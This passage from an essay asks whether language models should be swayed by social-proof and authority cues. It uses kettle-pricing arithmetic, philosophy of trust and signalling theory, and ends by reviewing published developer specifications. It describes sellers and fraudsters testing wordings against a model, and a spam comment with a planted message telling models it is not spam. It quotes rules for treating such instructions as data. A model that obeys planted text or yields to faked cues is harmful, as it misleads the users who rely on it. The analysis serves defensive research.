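Adding prices to the example shows what each position is worth. Suppose a good kettle is worth $20 more to the shopper than it costs, and a bad one wastes $40. An endorsed kettle from the honest market then gains the shopper 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = $14 on average. An endorsed kettle from the market where everyone copies the phrase loses 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = $10. If h is the share of endorsed kettles that come from the honest market, the average results per endorsed kettle are:

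- Removal: $0, because a shopper who is only 50% sure should not buy.
- Retention, with the old weight: 14h − 10(1 − h) dollars.
- Weighting, for a reader who can tell the two markets apart: 14h dollars.

Retention beats removal when h is above 10/24, or about 42%. Weighting never does worse than either, but only because the example assumes the reader knows which market each kettle comes from. A reader who can't tell can only choose between removal and retention.

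### The case for removal

Sellers and fraudsters can practise on a model in ways they can't on a person. A seller can give the same model a thousand versions of a product description, changing one phrase at a time, and keep the version the model picks most often. The reward can be large. With GPT-4o, a single best-seller claim could offset a price about a fifth higher.

When many people rely on the same model, their mistakes also tend to happen together. Suppose a scam email has a 10% chance of fooling any one person. If 1,000 people read it, it will fool about 100 of them, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Now suppose that all 1,000 let the same assistant handle their mail, and that only one of ten possible wordings fools it. That wording would fool the assistant for all 1,000 people, while the other nine would fool it for none. The average number of victims is the same, but a fraudster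 who tests the wordings first will send only the one that works. This is an extreme case, because real assistants' answers are partly random and depend on what each user has told them.

A model may also need shortcuts less than people do. The two-route theory explains people's reliance on cues partly by their limited time and attention. An assistant can read ten full product descriptions in seconds, so it saves little by trusting the word "experts" instead of checking the specifications.

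The best reply is that cues do more than save effort. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. No author could have done the whole experiment alone, and each had to accept parts of the work they couldn't check. Hardwig argued that they were still justified in believing the result, because good reason to think that other people have the evidence for a claim can be good reason to believe it. He concluded that it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself.

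A model also depends on others whenever the text in front of it can't settle a question. It can't repeat a clinical trial, for example. A small DeepSeek model would have been much more accurate on medical questions if it had followed a physician who is usually right, and training it not to respond to physicians would remove that benefit. Training only to resist persuasion left one large model almost unable to accept a true correction.

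Removing the susceptibility can also harm honest writers if training goes too far. A model that gives "experts recommend" no weight treats a shop that truthfully uses the phrase the same as one that leaves it out. If training instead teaches the model to count the phrase against a shop, one with a real recommendation does worse by mentioning it. Spam filters already block some honest newsletters because of their vocabulary, and a model trained this way could do the same to product descriptions, job applications and charity appeals. People would be penalised for writing in a style they learned at work or school because fraudsters had copied it.

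The argument from scale also applies to excessive doubt. If a widely used model dismisses a genuine product recall because the notice sounds urgent and official, it will probably do so for every user who asks about it. Scale therefore makes it important that a model gives each cue the right weight, and favours removing susceptibility only to cues that are false or empty most of the time.

### The case for retention

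The philosopher Neil Levy gives the fullest defence of following social cues in *Bad Beliefs* (2021). He defines bad beliefs as those that conflict with the beliefs of the relevant experts, such as climate change denial. Levy argues that people who hold them are often responding sensibly to misleading evidence, whereas the usual explanation is that they are lazy or irrational.

Levy's argument relies on higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about who believes a claim and how reliable they are, rather than about the subject itself. Most people who accept climate science have not examined the temperature records. They trust scientists, broadcasters and the people around them. Someone who rejects climate science may be reasoning in much the same way but trusting different people. Levy extends the argument to nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. A canteen that puts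 the salad first implicitly recommends it, and following a recommendation can be reasonable.

On this view, a model that favours a best-seller may be treating customers' choices as evidence. Removing that tendency would make the model less rational, as a person would be if they refused to believe anything they had not checked.

Much of the reply also comes from Levy, who argues that bad beliefs spread when people pollute the environment with imitations of expertise, and that cleaning up the environment will usually help more than telling individuals to think for themselves. Keeping the susceptibility is therefore reasonable for a model that reads only medical textbooks, but much riskier for one that reads sales pages, where every writer has a motive to imitate an expert. Levy's defence also covers only responses to evidence, so it doesn't cover models' responses to a second copy of the same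 record or to a rewording of the same return rate. Those responses need correction even if his account of human belief is right.

Another argument for keeping the susceptibility is that it helps models simulate people. Social scientists use models in place of human participants to simulate online discussions, elections and group decisions. A charity could use one to compare twenty versions of an appeal and send donors the best, and a security team could test training emails without involving staff. A model that no longer responded to social proof would be of little use for predicting how donors respond to it.

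Current models are poor substitutes for people because their judgments of persuasive replies matched those of real readers only slightly more often than chance. Chen and colleagues also found that agreement was about equally low whether the original post made a claim of fact, a value judgment or a policy proposal, so researchers can't solve the problem by choosing a suitable kind of topic. Chen and colleagues warn that simulations that assume human-like reasoning may produce distorted results.

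Better simulations may be possible, but they don't require a gullible assistant. Developers can train one model to predict how people react and another to advise customers. Even a single model could predict a reaction without having it, just as an advertising executive can know that a deadline will work on shoppers without feeling rushed to buy. But a separate model costs money, and small research groups often rely on models that companies sell to the public. These groups would have a reason to want some models with public weights that developers had not trained to resist persuasion.

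### Weighing a cue by how hard it is to fake

Someone who can't judge a subject directly can still judge the people who talk about it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers the other, whether other experts agree, what those who assess expertise (including the institutions that award credentials) think of them, whether they have interests that could bias them, and how often they have been right before.

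Goldman thought an expert's past performance was especially useful because a novice can check some of it. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether one happens on the day an astronomer predicted. A record of correct public predictions is also hard to fake.

Agreement is much easier to fake. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would repeat it whether or not it was true. In Bayesian terms, a second person's agreement changes the odds by

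P(second person agrees | first person is right) / P(second person agrees | first person is wrong)

A follower who always agrees would do so whether the first person was right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For an independent observer who would agree 80% of the time if the first person were right and 20% if they were wrong, the ratio is 4, so their agreement quadruples the odds. A model that used this rule would ignore a second copy of a social media post but give weight to a second independent witness.

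People already do some of this. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues argue that humans have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation. Some assess whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others compare a claim with what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people can walk close to strangers because everyone pays some attention to where others are going, and more when someone moves erratically. Vigilance likewise makes it safe to trust other people most of the time. This supports weighting over removal, since a listener who discounted everyone would avoid the risks of communication but lose its benefits.

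The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can stay informative even when everyone wants to send it. It must cost more for those who lack the quality it is supposed to show. If a certificate brings a seller extra profit G, only good sellers will get one when

cost to a good seller < G < cost to a bad seller

Suppose a laboratory certificate costs the maker of a good kettle $5,000 in testing, while the maker of a bad kettle would have to spend $50,000 on a redesign or a bribe to pass. If the certificate brings in $20,000, only the maker of the good kettle will get it. The words "experts recommend" cost both makers nothing, so both will use them.

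The same formula shows why a cue can become less reliable as models become popular. If an assistant with millions of users starts to favour certified kettles, the certificate may bring in $60,000 instead of $20,000. Cheating then pays for the bad maker as well. Whether a cue is hard enough to fake depends on what someone would gain by faking it, and that gain grows when models rely on the cue.

Text creates a further difficulty, because a false certificate number takes no more effort to type than a vague appeal to experts. Chu and Hou's invented skincare brand did well with the help of an invented clinical trial, which the models couldn't check. What is hard to fake is usually where the text comes from:

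| What the model reads | What a dishonest seller must do to fake it | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts recommend" in the seller's description | Type it | Give it little weight |
| A named laboratory and certificate number in the description | Type it and hope that nobody checks | Look it up before relying on it |
| The same certificate in the laboratory's own register | Cheat in the test or break into the register | Give it substantial weight |
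| The same praise on five websites | Copy it | Count it once, unless the writers are independent |

Developers can test whether a model weighs cues well by putting the sentence "The laboratory certified this kettle" in the seller's description in one version of the test and in the laboratory's register in another. The model should respond strongly to the sentence in the register and weakly to it in the seller's description. A model that responds equally to both has learned to react to the words alone, and one that responds to neither no longer defers to real expertise.

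Weighting has its own drawbacks. A small firm may make an excellent kettle but be unable to pay for a test, and a model that trusts only expensive signals would favour its larger competitors. Expense alone also guarantees little, since a television campaign mainly shows that the seller has money to spend. And a model can misjudge the source, for example by mistaking a copied web page for the real register.

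None of the training experiments described earlier was designed to teach this skill. Schuster and colleagues came closest when they trained a model to discount repetition while preserving most of its preferences between sources. Removal is easier to train because the target is the answer the model gives without the cue. To train weighting, developers need examples in which the same phrase is sometimes good evidence and sometimes worthless, and the model has enough information to tell which. When it lacks that information, as with an unknown seller's claim that it can't look up, giving the cue almost no weight is safer, so weighting and removal lead to nearly the same behaviour.

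### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and the aims in those descriptions are closer to weighting than to either of the other positions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the sources of a model's instructions in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by those of the developers who build on its models, and then by users' requests. Quoted text, attached files and search results have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information about the text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model has to decide whether a comment on a web page is spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency, and the model should label it as spam even though it includes a message telling language models that it is "definitely not spam".

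OpenAI's rule is that persuasive pressure from a user should not change how the model interprets instructions that rank above the user's. This applies even if the user orders the model to ignore its instructions, warns that thousands of people will die unless it complies, or offers a clever reinterpretation of the rules.

OpenAI tells the model to decide how much to trust other text by considering where it came from and how much control the user probably has over it. A file of instructions in the project the user is working on deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. This resembles weighting, because trust depends more on the text's origin than on its wording.

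OpenAI has since replaced that version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a new edition organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two editions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI now names manipulation by third parties as one of the three main sources of risk. An earlier update, dated 18 August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

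Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model doesn't learn from them how to handle difficult cases. The older spam example has the same weakness, since the cryptocurrency advertisement would be spam even without its message to language models. A harder test would be a helpful comment left on a dog-care page by someone who claims to be a vet and links to their own practice.

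Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also distinguishes between kinds of claim. Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to treat instructions in documents and search results as information. Claude may say more about a medicine's maximum doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people sometimes pose as doctors to get such answers. When Claude works with other AI systems, it should be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency.

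Anthropic's firmest rule on persuasion covers a short list of things Claude must never do, such as help create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude may admit that an argument for doing one of these things is interesting, or that it can't immediately answer it, but it should still refuse. This amounts to removing the susceptibility in a limited form, which makes sense where a single mistake could be catastrophic and there is hardly ever a good reason to give in, unlike in everyday tasks such as recommending a kettle.

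These documents describe aims, and finished models may not meet them. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's answers might not always live up to it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz includes claims of authority among the unanswered questions.

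The rules on untrusted text also cover commands more clearly than evidence. The phrase "Recommended by audio experts" on a product page isn't a command, so a model could refuse every hidden command on the page and still recommend the headphones over a cheaper, equivalent pair, as GPT-4o often did.
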